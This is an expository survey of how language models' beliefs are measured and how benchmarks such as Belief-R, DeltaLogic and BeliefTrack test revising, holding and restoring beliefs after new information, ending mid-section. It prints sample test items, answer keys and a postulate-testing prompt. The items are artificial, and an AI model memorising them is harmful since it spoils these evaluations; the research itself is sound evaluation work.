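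A single sampled answer doesn't show whether the model gives that answer 55% or 99% of the time. Repeating the question gives an estimate of the rate, but a precise estimate takes many samples. If a model answers "yes" half the time, the standard error of the observed share is 0.05 after 100 samples and 0.02 after 625. Xu and colleagues selected questions that their model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, but a question with a true success rate of 90% would still pass that filter about one time in 24. The frequency of an answer also isn't the same as the model's degree of belief, because a model that assigns a claim a 70% probability and always gives the likelier answer will answer "yes" every time.

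Next-token probabilities avoid the sampling noise. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use them to define a model's credence in a proposition p. They take the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, do the same for dissenting, and divide:

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

In practice, "yes" and "no" often stand in for the full lists. If "yes" has probability 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, the credence is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, and the remaining 0.60, which belongs to refusals and evasions, is ignored. But probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.75, even though a model with those probabilities would hardly ever answer the question. Li and colleagues therefore interpreted a readout only where the admissible answers held at least 0.3 of the total probability. They also checked whether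 the probability of heads as the next outcome tracked a long record of tosses at all. In two of their six local models it didn't, so the readout from those models carried no information about the coin.

A model can also express confidence in its wording, which token probabilities don't measure. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter* can give that title a probability of 80%. It can also write, with a probability of 100%, that it is 80% sure the album is *Cowboy Carter*. Developers usually train chat models on human ratings of their replies, which may lead the models to express uncertainty in words instead of probabilities. Nobody knows which way a given model expresses its confidence.

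A stated probability is easy to collect and read, but it can change with the exact question. The weak response to a record of coin tosses that Li and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B depended partly on the question. Across their three smallest models, estimates for the next hundred tosses followed the record with slopes of only 0.02 to 0.32, where 1 means following it fully. When Li and colleagues asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, which has the same correct answer, the slopes were 0.43 to 0.66. How the evidence is written also affects which readout shows its effect.

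A model's choices depend on its goals as well as its beliefs, and they give only a rough measure of those beliefs. A model that screens patients whenever the probability of disease is at least 10% makes the same choice at 15% and at 90%, so its belief can change a lot without changing its choice. Posing the choice with several different thresholds narrows the belief down to a range.

Probes can pick up information that never reaches the output, but they need labelled examples. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that the labels bring in outside information, which makes it hard to treat the result as the model's own belief. Wu (2026) describes a second problem in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, using two simple systems. Both store the same fact after seeing an example and report it correctly, but only one uses it to classify new items,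 and the other gets half of them wrong. A suitable probe would find the fact in both systems. To show that a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the stored information and check whether the answers change to match.

### Whether the stated number guides decisions

Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's decisions could be based on the probabilities it gives. They provide a patient's details and ask how likely a disease is, and in a separate context they ask for a decision about the same patient. Stating a belief may change how a person then acts, and using separate contexts rules this out for a model. Separate contexts also help in a revision test, because any prior the model gives in the conversation becomes part of its later input.

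A model might give many patients the same 30% chance of disease but decide to treat only some of them. If that probability reflects everything the model has gathered about the disease, the treated patients should turn out to be ill no more often than the rest. If they are ill more often, the model used information in its decisions that it left out of the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues also check that the model chooses actions suited to the disease more often as its stated probability rises. Neither test requires knowing how the model values the outcomes, but the first requires the true diagnoses.

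Across four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information that their stated probabilities lacked, though the gap was fairly small for the strongest models. Passing the first test would not have proved much by itself, because an agent that states random numbers and acts at random would also pass.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder treat each readout as a noisy measurement of one hidden degree of belief. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average.

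Each case came with sixteen prompts. In three, the model had to give the probability, once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among five ranges. In the other thirteen, it had to make a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve covered four probability thresholds, each presented in three ways. For a 10% threshold, for example, one prompt stated the threshold outright, another described missing a sick patient as nine times as bad as screening a healthy one, and the third offered a bet that wins nine points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise.

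The hidden belief z lies between 0 and 1. Stated probabilities scatter around it, and the chance of a positive decision depends on it through

logit P(act) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). A higher z always makes the action more likely. For each prompt, α and β determine the point at which the model is as likely to act as not, and how sharply its behaviour changes there. Smolin and Wilder estimated these values on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability reports and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse.

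For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve them. In the best models, the single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance performance of all the other answers combined, so testers could save money by asking only for that probability.

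The weaker models also showed framing effects, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. The comparison may make some weak models look better than they are, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all sixteen answers were readable. That left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and all of them for GPT-5.6 Terra.

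These results concern beliefs at one moment, because the models received no new evidence between prompts. Ann and Ben, who both expect heads with probability 0.50, could give identical answers to all sixteen questions about the next toss. Some of the agreement may also arise simply because every prompt mentions the same facts. For example, a patient's age of seventy may raise every answer.

### Beliefs of a model and beliefs of an instance

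Another experiment in the same paper partly addresses that worry by holding the case fixed. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about a case five separate times and gave five independent probability estimates each time. With 30 cases, this produced 750 estimates per model and domain. About half of the variation among estimates for the same case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them.

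Smolin and Wilder then collected all sixteen answers after each of twenty pieces of reasoning per case. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, so instances with the same weights tended to share beliefs. But answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, so beliefs also depended partly on the instance.

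In a revision test, a model's estimate can change even when it gets no new information. Suppose its estimates for one case have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the earlier and later estimates come from separate reasoning runs, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.14. If both follow the same reasoning, and that reasoning accounts for half the variance, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.10. Averaging over many runs also reduces the noise, but it measures the model's general behavior, while a user usually has only one conversation.

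### When words and actions change by different amounts

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured models' stated beliefs and behaviour separately, before and after a task. In some runs, a model debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with a second model, or read that model's attempts to persuade it. In others, it read long political texts or did research on the web, and the questions about its beliefs came from a survey of 51 political issues.

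The model stated its belief by choosing between two opposing statements. In the debate and persuasion runs, it also rated its agreement from 0 to 100. The behaviour test had the model describe what it would do or pick a software tool to complete a task. Each option implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. Another model, GPT-5-mini, classified each action by the position it expressed. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each measure changed for some of the 2025 models.

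| Model and task | Stated belief | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7 | 40.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5, persuasion with information | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, persuasion with information | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5, web research | 1.7 | 9.9 |

After a debate, GPT-5's statements changed more than twice as much as Claude Sonnet 4's, but the two models' behavior changed by about the same amount. A ranking of the two models would therefore depend on whether the tester measured statements or behavior.

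Even the two measures of stated belief gave different results. Of the five persuasion techniques, appeals to values changed GPT-5's choice between the statements least often (60.8%) but moved its agreement rating furthest (35.6 points). This can happen because the choice changes only when the model crosses the midpoint, while the rating also changes when the model moves without crossing it. Stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on, so a short test would have missed much of the change in behaviour.

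Geng and colleagues conclude that belief and behaviour are correlated but not always interchangeable. Their percentages count all changes, whether or not they were justified, so they measure how readily a model changes, not how well it revises. Matching percentages for belief and behaviour wouldn't show that the two agree, because they could change on different questions.

### Is there a belief to revise?

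In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) make a practical case for saying that language models have beliefs, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Whether people call a raccoon's internal state a belief or a data structure, they will predict its behaviour by working out what it takes to be true. Stricter definitions would exclude many beliefs that people sincerely profess. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues instead use criteria that can be met to different degrees, such as sensitivity to new information and some logical consistency. Their models, with about 100 million parameters, met these criteria only to a limited extent and gave consistent answers to paraphrased questions less than 70% of the time. Smolin and Wilder's results make the practical case much stronger for today's capable models, at least in one-off decisions.

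Hase and colleagues (2024) question whether a model has a single set of beliefs. A model learns from text by many authors who contradict each other, so it may simulate agents, writing what the kind of author suggested by the context would write. A correction might then change one simulated character and leave the others as they were. A model may also resemble a database, which has no aim of keeping its entries consistent. Hase and colleagues acknowledge, as a point against both views, that developers train chat models to be truthful and to avoid contradictions. This training pushes the models towards one view of the world, but nobody knows how far.

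Another doubt raised in the critique is that models may never have learned to revise their beliefs. The training text and the human ratings are both static, so neither rewards a model for taking in new facts correctly. When engineers edit a fact into the weights with a few extra training steps, they can't assume that this triggers an existing ability to work out the consequences. The critique's own test of edited models supports this doubt. It does mention one sign of such an ability, which is that models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative during fine-tuning.

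This doubt seems weaker when the new information arrives in the context. Ordinary text contains many corrections and changes of mind, and predicting it well requires following them. Wu also cites controlled experiments in which small models came very close to exact Bayesian predictions, but warns that this doesn't show that models treat arbitrary prompts the same way.

Hofweber and colleagues ask which norms of rationality apply to a model. A belief is defective if it is false, but an imagined scenario is not. If developers train a model only to predict text, its internal states are good or bad according to how well they help predict text, even if they represent the world. On this argument, such a model has no beliefs, and it isn't irrational when it reproduces the contradictions in its training text. Training for truthfulness can change this by making truth part of what the internal states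 are for. A model trained this way ought to avoid contradictions, and its credences ought to obey the laws of probability.

The philosopher James Joyce's argument for the laws of probability uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A model with a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain scores 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that for every set of credences that violates the laws of probability, another set is closer to the truth whatever happens.

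Hofweber and colleagues do not extend the argument to revision. They argue that Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system without perception, and because fine-tuning and editing change a model from outside. In their view, the model ought to be coherent again after such a change, but no norm governs how it regains coherence.

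If they are right, a revision test can't show that a model is irrational. But this looks like the weakest step in their argument, because they accept that people get evidence from others in conversation, and a user's correction in the context looks very similar. The test is also useful whether or not norms of rationality apply to the model. Someone who corrects a flight's departure time needs the model's next proposal to reflect the change.

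Even if a model has beliefs, its answer can change without any of them changing. Wu points out that the model may have recomputed its answer and got a different result, or taken on a different role in the conversation, without changing any commitment. A scientist does something similar when she derives predictions from a theory she considers false.

Wu uses the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's account of belief to show how hard it is to tell these cases apart. On that account, an agent believes p only if p stays more likely than not under every supposition compatible with all of the agent's beliefs. So if a model believes p and uses Bayes' rule to update on information compatible with all its beliefs, it can't end up believing the opposite. If its answer flips anyway, at least one of these assumptions is false, but a tester can't tell which from the two recorded answers alone. The model may never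 have believed p, the information may have contradicted something else it believed, or one of the answers may not have expressed a belief.

### Choosing readouts and keeping them fixed

Additional measurements can help show whether a changed answer reflects a changed belief. Repeating the question without new information shows how often the answer changes just from asking again. Giving the model a decision that depends on the belief, in a separate copy of the conversation, shows whether the change affects more than its stated answer.

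A tester should measure the model's belief in more than one way, report each method, including the exact prompt and the number of samples, and use the same methods before and after the new information. Switching methods partway through can make it look as if the model revised its belief when it didn't. Suppose a weak model states a probability of 0.25, reads an irrelevant passage, and then declines a bet that is worth taking at any probability above 0.20. Its belief seems to have fallen, but weak models often demand better odds before accepting a bet, and it might have declined the same bet before reading the passage.

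A stated probability works well together with decisions at several thresholds. If a laboratory result moves the stated probability of kidney disease from 0.15 to 0.60, a model told to screen at 10% should recommend screening both times, so that decision can't be used to detect the revision. At a threshold of 33.3%, the recommendation should change. If it doesn't, the model isn't acting on its revised probability.

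## Writing items that call for revising, holding or restoring a belief

After choosing a readout, testers write the new information. A *revise item* gives the model a reason to change its answer, and a *hold item* adds text that should not change the answer. A *restore item* adds information that overturns the first answer and then a correction that withdraws that information, so the model should return to what it believed before.

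A test with only or mostly one kind of item can give a high score to a model that always changes its answer or never does. Suppose a test has 80 revise items and 20 hold items, all of them yes-or-no questions. A model that switches its answer whenever it reads anything new scores 80%, and a model that never switches scores 20%. With 50 items of each kind, both models score 50%. Balancing the items therefore keeps either model from scoring well, but the total doesn't show which habit a model has. Two separate rates can show this. The *inertia rate* is the share of revise items on which the model keeps its old answer, and the *over-revision rate* is the share of hold items on which it gives up its old answer.

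A model can score zero on both rates and still handle corrections badly. In a restore item, the laboratory withdraws its report that the culprit is left-handed, and the detective should return to suspect 1. A model that accepts every contradiction but ignores every withdrawal would pass all the revise and hold items and fail the restore items. Restore items work best with more than two possible answers, because on a yes-or-no question a model that always switches its answer will switch back and pass.

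### A third premise that may or may not matter

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early dataset of this kind, Belief-R. The dataset is adapted from the suppression task, an experiment on human reasoning that Ruth Byrne published in 1989. An item starts with two premises: if a student has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and she has an essay to finish. The model should conclude that she will study late.

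The revise item then adds a third premise, that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library. Most people take this to mean that the library has to be open, so they now answer that she may or may not study late. In the hold item, the third premise is that if she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library. That is just another reason to go, so the first conclusion stands. The two items make a good pair because they have the same grammatical form, and a model has to know something about libraries to tell them apart. In half of the items, the inference runs backwards, from the student not studying late to her having no essay to finish.

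Wilie and colleagues used GPT-4 models to write the premises from a collection of everyday causes and effects. Five people then judged each question, and the dataset keeps only those on which at least four agreed, about 65% of the original set. The final dataset has 1,074 revise items and 670 hold items. A model that always answered "may or may not" would get 62% of all items right, so they score the two groups separately and average the two accuracies, which gives that model 50%.

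The strongest of the roughly thirty models tested were from the generation of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. The best models averaged around 50% across the two kinds of item, no better than a model that always revised or always held. Most of the smaller models almost never revised. Among the models that did, those better at revising tended to be worse at holding. Asking the models to reason step by step made no significant difference, and asking them to plan first added about one percentage point. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the trade-off is a good reason to report accuracy on revising and holding separately.

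The answer key is open to dispute. In classical logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, and the question asks what *necessarily* follows. The premise about opening hours contradicts nothing, so the AGM postulate of Vacuity also requires the model to keep its conclusion. The key is correct only when "if" is taken to describe what normally happens and to allow exceptions, which is how people usually read it. Wilie and colleagues acknowledge that the third premise doesn't explicitly say that studying late depends on the library being open. A model that still concludes the student will study late may be failing to revise its answer, or it may be following classical logic, and its score doesn't distinguish the two. Replacing the first premise with "if she has an essay to finish and the library is open, she will study late" would remove the ambiguity.

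### Facts that come and go over several turns

In the benchmark *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025), each turn of a conversation adds or removes facts and rules, and the model has to reassess its conclusion. A short dialogue of this type can contain all three kinds of item. In the example below, the question is always whether Mia can open the archive, and the rule throughout is that anyone with a key or a door code can.

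| Turn | Change | Correct answer | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start: Mia has a key. Mia has a door code. | Yes | First answer |
| 2 | Remove: Mia has a key. | Yes | Hold |
| 3 | Remove: Mia has a door code. | Unknown | Revise |
| 4 | Put back: Mia has a key. | Yes | Restore |

The second and third turns look alike, but only the third changes the answer, because at the second turn Mia still has the code. Without items like the second turn, a model could pass by giving up its conclusion after every removal.

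Helwe and colleagues report that models often failed to stay logically consistent as the premises changed. But long dialogues make individual failures harder to score. If a model fails to revise its answer and wrongly says "yes" at the third turn, it will probably get the fourth turn right without having restored anything. A restore item is therefore informative only when the model got the preceding revision right.

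### One small edit after the first answer

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) turns ordinary logic problems into revision tests. The model answers a question from a set of premises with "true", "false" or "uncertain", then sees the same set with one small edit and answers again. For example, the question might be whether Tom has a key, given that everyone on the night shift has one and that Tom is on the night shift. If the edit deletes the premise about Tom's shift, the answer should change from "true" to "uncertain". Other edits add a premise that supports the conclusion, a fact that defeats it, or an irrelevant fact.

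Dhanda defines the two error rates only over episodes in which the first answer was right:

inertia = P(second answer = first answer | the answer should change, first answer right)

over-revision = P(second answer ≠ first answer | the answer should stay, first answer right)

This keeps a model's inability to solve the original problem from affecting the rates. For the same reason, *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct and checks only whether the model's belief stays consistent when the context grows. That works for hold items but not for revise items, which need an answer that the new information makes wrong.

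Dhanda tested four small models, with these results:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| First answers right | 0.300 | 0.667 | 0.650 | 0.950 |
| Revised answers right | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.450 | 0.850 |
| Inertia | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Over-revision | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| "Uncertain" after the edit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.350 |

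The samples are very small. Qwen3-1.7B went from 20 right answers to 14, and a 95% interval for 14 out of 30 is about 30% to 64%. Phi-4-mini's over-revision rate of 0.100 must be one episode out of ten. Dhanda presents the results as evidence that these failures exist, not as a ranking.

The last row matters as much as the inertia rates. Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to every item after the edit. It was therefore right whenever the edit removed the support for a conclusion, but only because "uncertain" was the correct answer to those items. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B never answered "uncertain", so they got all of those items wrong.

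Dhanda interprets the results for the two larger Qwen models as inertia. Qwen3-1.7B got every episode with added support right and every episode with removed support or a defeating fact wrong, and it never changed a correct answer after an irrelevant edit. A model that answered "true" to every question would show the same pattern. The formula above would give such a model an inertia of 1.000, while the published rate for Qwen3-1.7B is 0.600, so this explanation fits only if the published rate divides by all the episodes that called for a change. It is still worth ruling out by reporting how often each label came up before and after the edit.

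Another useful check is to show the edited premises to a copy of the model that hasn't answered anything yet. If that copy gives the same wrong answer, the error comes from the model's logic rather than its first answer. DeltaLogic's findings are also limited because Dhanda compared the probabilities of the three labels without letting the models reason in writing, which might have helped them.

### Keeping track of every answer that is still possible

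Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, ask the model for more than a single answer. In their benchmark, BeliefTrack, each puzzle has a fixed list of candidate answers, and at every turn the model has to name all those that fit the evidence so far. A program works out the correct set, which Xu and colleagues call the oracle belief state:

S*ₜ = all candidates that agree with every piece of evidence in force at turn t

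The model's answer counts as correct only if it matches this set exactly.

The first type of puzzle, Rule Discovery, comes from Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which people try to guess a hidden rule about triples of numbers. A host presents a triple and reports whether it satisfies the rule. The example below uses four of the benchmark's candidate rules: the numbers ascend, their sum is greater than 10, they are at most 5 apart, and their product is positive.

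| Turn | Evidence | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6: yes | All four |
| 2 | 1, 2, 9: yes | Ascending, sum, product |
| 3 | 9, 2, 1: no | Ascending |
| 4 | 2, 5, 8: yes | Ascending |
| 5 | Correction to turn 3: yes | Sum, product |

The fourth turn is a hold item because the new triple fits "ascending", the one remaining rule. The correction at the fifth turn rules out "ascending" and brings back two rules that the mistaken report had excluded. A model that only eliminates rules would have none left after this correction.

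The second type, Circuit Diagnosis, uses a circuit with one hidden fault. In one version, a battery and a switch feed two parallel branches, one with resistors R1 and R2 and the other with R3 and R4. Xu and colleagues build three kinds of item from such puzzles, and each has its own type of failure.

*Failed Stay* means giving a wrong set when the correct one hasn't changed. In a sample item, the first reading shows no current through R4, which could be due to a dead battery, an open switch, or a break in R3 or R4. Further readings show voltage at the battery and across R2, so only the two breaks remain possible. The next two turns repeat earlier readings. The model should keep naming both breaks and not settle on one just because it has received more text.

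*Failed Update* means giving a wrong set after a correction that changes which set is correct. In the sample item, a reading shows voltage across R3. This rules out a short circuit in R3 and a break in R4, since either would leave no voltage there. The next turn replaces that reading with voltage across R1 and R4, which makes both faults possible again and rules out several others. A correct answer therefore requires restoring some beliefs and revising others in one step.

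*Failed Isolation* means the model gets the puzzle right from the evidence alone but wrong when the turns also contain irrelevant remarks. In the sample item, the evidence is that no current flows through R2, and someone adds that a break in R1 seems less likely. Since no reading supports the remark, the model should keep a break in R1 on its list of possible faults.

Most of these remarks promote a candidate that the evidence has ruled out. They praise the candidate, confidently assert that it is correct, or invoke time pressure or high stakes. Confident assertions caused the most failures, praise usually caused the second most, and pressure caused the fewest. Such remarks are also a form of social influence, which raises separate questions about why a model gives in to them.

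### What the failure rates mean

In a pilot study with 135 Rule Discovery puzzles that included irrelevant remarks, error rates were 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0% for GPT-5.2. Xu and colleagues then studied two smaller models in detail. The table gives failure rates in percent.

| Model and method | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
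|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| with detailed instructions | 79.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 48.0 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| trained on rules | 0.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 28.3 | 35.0 |
| trained on circuits | 42.0 | 74.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, unchanged | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| with detailed instructions | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
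| trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

Xu and colleagues ran every item three times and counted it as failed if any run failed, which raises the reported failure rates. If a model has an independent 10% chance of failing an item on each run, its chance of failing at least once is 27% over three runs (1 − 0.9³) and 41% over five (1 − 0.9⁵). The rates in the table can't be converted back into single-run rates without knowing how the failures were distributed. Qwen3.5-9B failed 47.0% of items under this scoring, so its average failure rate per run could be anywhere from 16%, if each failed item failed only once, to 47%, if each failed every time.

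Strict scoring suits someone who needs a model to be right every time, and it stops a lucky guess from passing. But its rates aren't comparable with those from a test that averages over runs. It would be best to report the average rate, the strict rate and the number of runs.

The names of the failures can also be misleading, because the scores don't show as much as the names imply. An item counts as a Failed Update whenever the set after the correction is wrong, even if the model's set was already wrong before. Qwen2.5-7B failed nearly everything, including items on which nothing changed, so its 98.0% isn't evidence of a particular weakness in revising. It may have been bad at these puzzles in general. Dhanda's condition that the first answer must be right would help separate the two explanations.

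One transcript from Xu and colleagues shows how ordinary such a mistake can be. The model had correctly narrowed the list to one rule, that the middle number is either the largest or the smallest of the three. An earlier triple, 9, −3, −6, breaks this rule, and the host had answered "no" to it, which is consistent with the rule. Two turns later, the model went over the old evidence again. It remembered the evidence correctly but mixed up what a "no" implies, so it rejected the rule because the triple broke it, and ended up with an empty list.

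The model's list can also omit a candidate that the model seems to favour. When Xu and colleagues separately asked it to rank all the candidates, it sometimes gave first place to a correct candidate that was missing from its list. In other cases, candidates that a correction should have restored stayed low in the ranking, so the problem wasn't only in how the model wrote its answer.

### How far the correction is from the error

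Corrections often arrive long after the mistake, so Xu and colleagues varied the number of turns between them. With longer gaps, the unchanged models more often failed to update. Failures on hold items also increased with the number of redundant turns. Detailed instructions didn't reliably reduce either kind of failure.

Longer items can produce more failures even if models don't lose track of old evidence. If a mistake on any redundant turn counts as a Failed Stay, an item with more of these turns gives the model more chances to fail. A model that is right 95% of the time on every turn would get through two turns 90% of the time but eight turns only 66% of the time. Delayed corrections don't have this problem, because the score depends on a single turn. But a longer gap can add evidence that the model has to recheck when the correction arrives. Filling the gap with text that contains no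 evidence would separate the effect of distance from the effect of having more to recheck.

### Instructions, training and steering

The detailed instructions in the table cover the whole procedure, in which the model keeps a list of valid evidence, removes anything that a correction replaces, rechecks every candidate, and lets excluded candidates return. With these instructions, Qwen2.5-7B improved on every measure, though often only slightly. Qwen3.5-9B got worse on four of the six measures, so its errors apparently didn't come from not knowing the procedure. Its update failures on rules, for example, rose from 60.0% to 69.0%.

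Reinforcement learning worked much better. In this kind of training, a model produces several answers to the same prompt, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Xu and colleagues scored each answer by its overlap with the correct set:

reward = number of candidates in both sets / number of candidates in either set

If the correct set is {H, J}, the answer {H} scores 1/2, {H, J, K} scores 2/3, and {A} scores 0. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on rules with this overlap reward, its average failure rate across the six measures fell from 65.3% to 18.1%. Rewarding only exact matches reduced it to 31.1%.

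The training used only hold items and corrections, on one type of puzzle at a time, with different rules or faults from those in the test, but it still improved performance on the other type. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained only on rule puzzles, its update failures on circuit puzzles fell from 62.7% to 21.4%. It also became much better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although it had seen none in training. Its scores on general tests of school mathematics and broad knowledge hardly changed.

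Xu and colleagues conclude that the training improves how models manage beliefs in general. The transfer partly supports this, but both puzzles require a list of every candidate that fits the evidence. A model could improve on both by learning to check candidates one at a time, which may not help it correct a travel plan. The drop in Qwen2.5-7B's stay failures from 99.0% to 0.0% looks more like learning how to do the task than acquiring a new way of holding beliefs.

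In another experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit without training. They took cases that the trained model got right and the original got wrong, averaged the difference between the two models' activations just before the answer, and added that average to the original model's activations as a steering vector. On rules, this reduced stay failures by 78.6%, update failures by 92.3% and isolation failures by 48.8%, relative to the original rates. On circuits, the corresponding reductions were 20.7%, 23.5% and 12.8%.

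The circuit results are more reliable than the rule results. Xu and colleagues chose the layer and strength of the steering by trying many combinations on the same rule puzzles they used for evaluation, which inflates the results on rules. They then applied those settings to circuits without further adjustment. The vector seems to carry over something useful, but much less than one would expect from the average reduction of 46.1%.

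### What closed puzzles leave out

Every item in a closed puzzle has an exact answer, so annotators don't have to vote on what follows, as they did for Belief-R. A model also can't answer from facts it remembers from training, and a program can generate and score thousands of conversations. These properties make puzzles better for measuring inertia or the effect of a longer gap, where a few wrong entries in the answer key could hide the result. *AGM-Bench* also relies on formal standards, building its items on the AGM postulates.

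A drawback of the puzzle is that its rules fix in advance what counts as evidence. In BeliefTrack, a model is wrong to give any weight to a confident remark from the host, though outside the puzzle such a remark from someone who knows the circuit might be the best evidence available. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations mix corrections with preferences, doubts and emotions, and that a model which filters these too heavily may stop responding to legitimate feedback. Their tests on mathematics and general knowledge couldn't have detected this problem because they contain no feedback. Anyone who trains a model on such puzzles should also test it on ordinary conversations in which a casual remark ought to change the answer.

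It isn't always clear whether a surprise should lead to a revision. In *Beyond Local Surprise*, Liu, Jasti and colleagues (2026) consider a listener who can't see the scene a speaker is describing. Many language systems treat any mismatch with their current understanding as a cue to update it. Liu and colleagues suggest that conversation may be more conservative, with listeners using what they have already understood to interpret the mismatch. Whether a sentence belongs in a revise item or a hold item then depends on the rest of the conversation, so a simple program can't decide it.

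Corrections are also unusually clear in BeliefTrack, because the host labels them as corrections and names the turn they replace. The traveller who rejected a flight before 6 p.m. did neither. To measure how much the label helps, a test writer could write each correction twice, once with the label and turn number and once as a user would put it, with everything else the same. A model that passes only the labelled version can restore a belief but can't tell which one the user means.

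## Testing the rationality postulates in one revision and in a series

A postulate such as Success or C2 covers every belief set and every piece of new information, so a test can only sample from it. The tester gives the model a few beliefs, sends it a message, and asks questions to which certain answers would break the postulate. All the examples in the next two tables start from the same prompt:

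> The parcel is in the hall. If the parcel is in the hall, the alarm is on. If the gate is open, the lamp is lit. The clock is slow. Treat these statements as all you know, and treat every later message as correct. Answer each question with "yes", "no" or "can't tell".

The model is instructed to treat later messages as correct because, according to *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021), revision theory deals with new information that is correct beyond any doubt.

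Before sending a message, the tester should check that the model answers "yes" about the parcel, the alarm and the clock, and "can't tell" about the gate and the lamp. If it doesn't, it lacks the belief set that the test requires.

### One message

| Postulate | Message | Questions | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The alarm is off. | Is the alarm on? | Any answer except "no" |
| Consistency | The alarm is off. | Is the alarm on? Is the parcel in the hall? If the parcel is in the hall, is the alarm on? | "No", "yes", "yes" |
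| Inclusion | The gate is open. | Has the dog got out? | "Yes" or "no" |
| Vacuity | The gate is open. | Is the parcel in the hall? Is the alarm on? Is the clock slow? Is the lamp lit? | Any answer except "yes" |
| Extensionality | To one copy: It is not true that the parcel is in the hall and the clock is slow. To another: The parcel is not in the hall, or the clock is not slow, or both. | Is the parcel in the hall? Is the clock slow? | The two copies give different answers |
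| Preservation (unrelated beliefs stay) | The alarm is off. | Is the clock slow? | Any answer except "yes" |

The Extensionality item needs a control. The message forces the model to doubt the parcel or the clock, and nothing in the prompt favours either. A model that picks one at random will often give different answers to two identically worded prompts. Only differences beyond that baseline rate are due to the wording.

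A model can pass most of these items without ever combining new information with old. A model that believes only the latest message fails Vacuity and Preservation, and one that ignores every message fails Success and Vacuity. Each passes the other four postulates and would average 67%, so testers should report results for each postulate separately.

Closure, the requirement that an agent accept everything that follows from its beliefs, isn't in the table because no finite set of questions can establish it. The prompt mentions five basic facts, each true or false, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible situations. A statement is true in some of these and false in the rest, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different statements, and any number of correct answers still leaves most consequences unchecked. A tester can catch a failure, though, for instance when a model accepts "the parcel is in the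 hall" and "if the parcel is in the hall, the alarm is on" but says it can't tell whether the alarm is on.

One way around this is to ask the model which of the 32 situations are still possible. The starting prompt leaves three. BeliefTrack, the puzzle benchmark by Xu and colleagues, does this by asking for every candidate that fits the evidence. The list determines a whole belief set only if the model also accepts whatever holds in all the situations it listed, so this method assumes Closure instead of testing it.

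### Two messages

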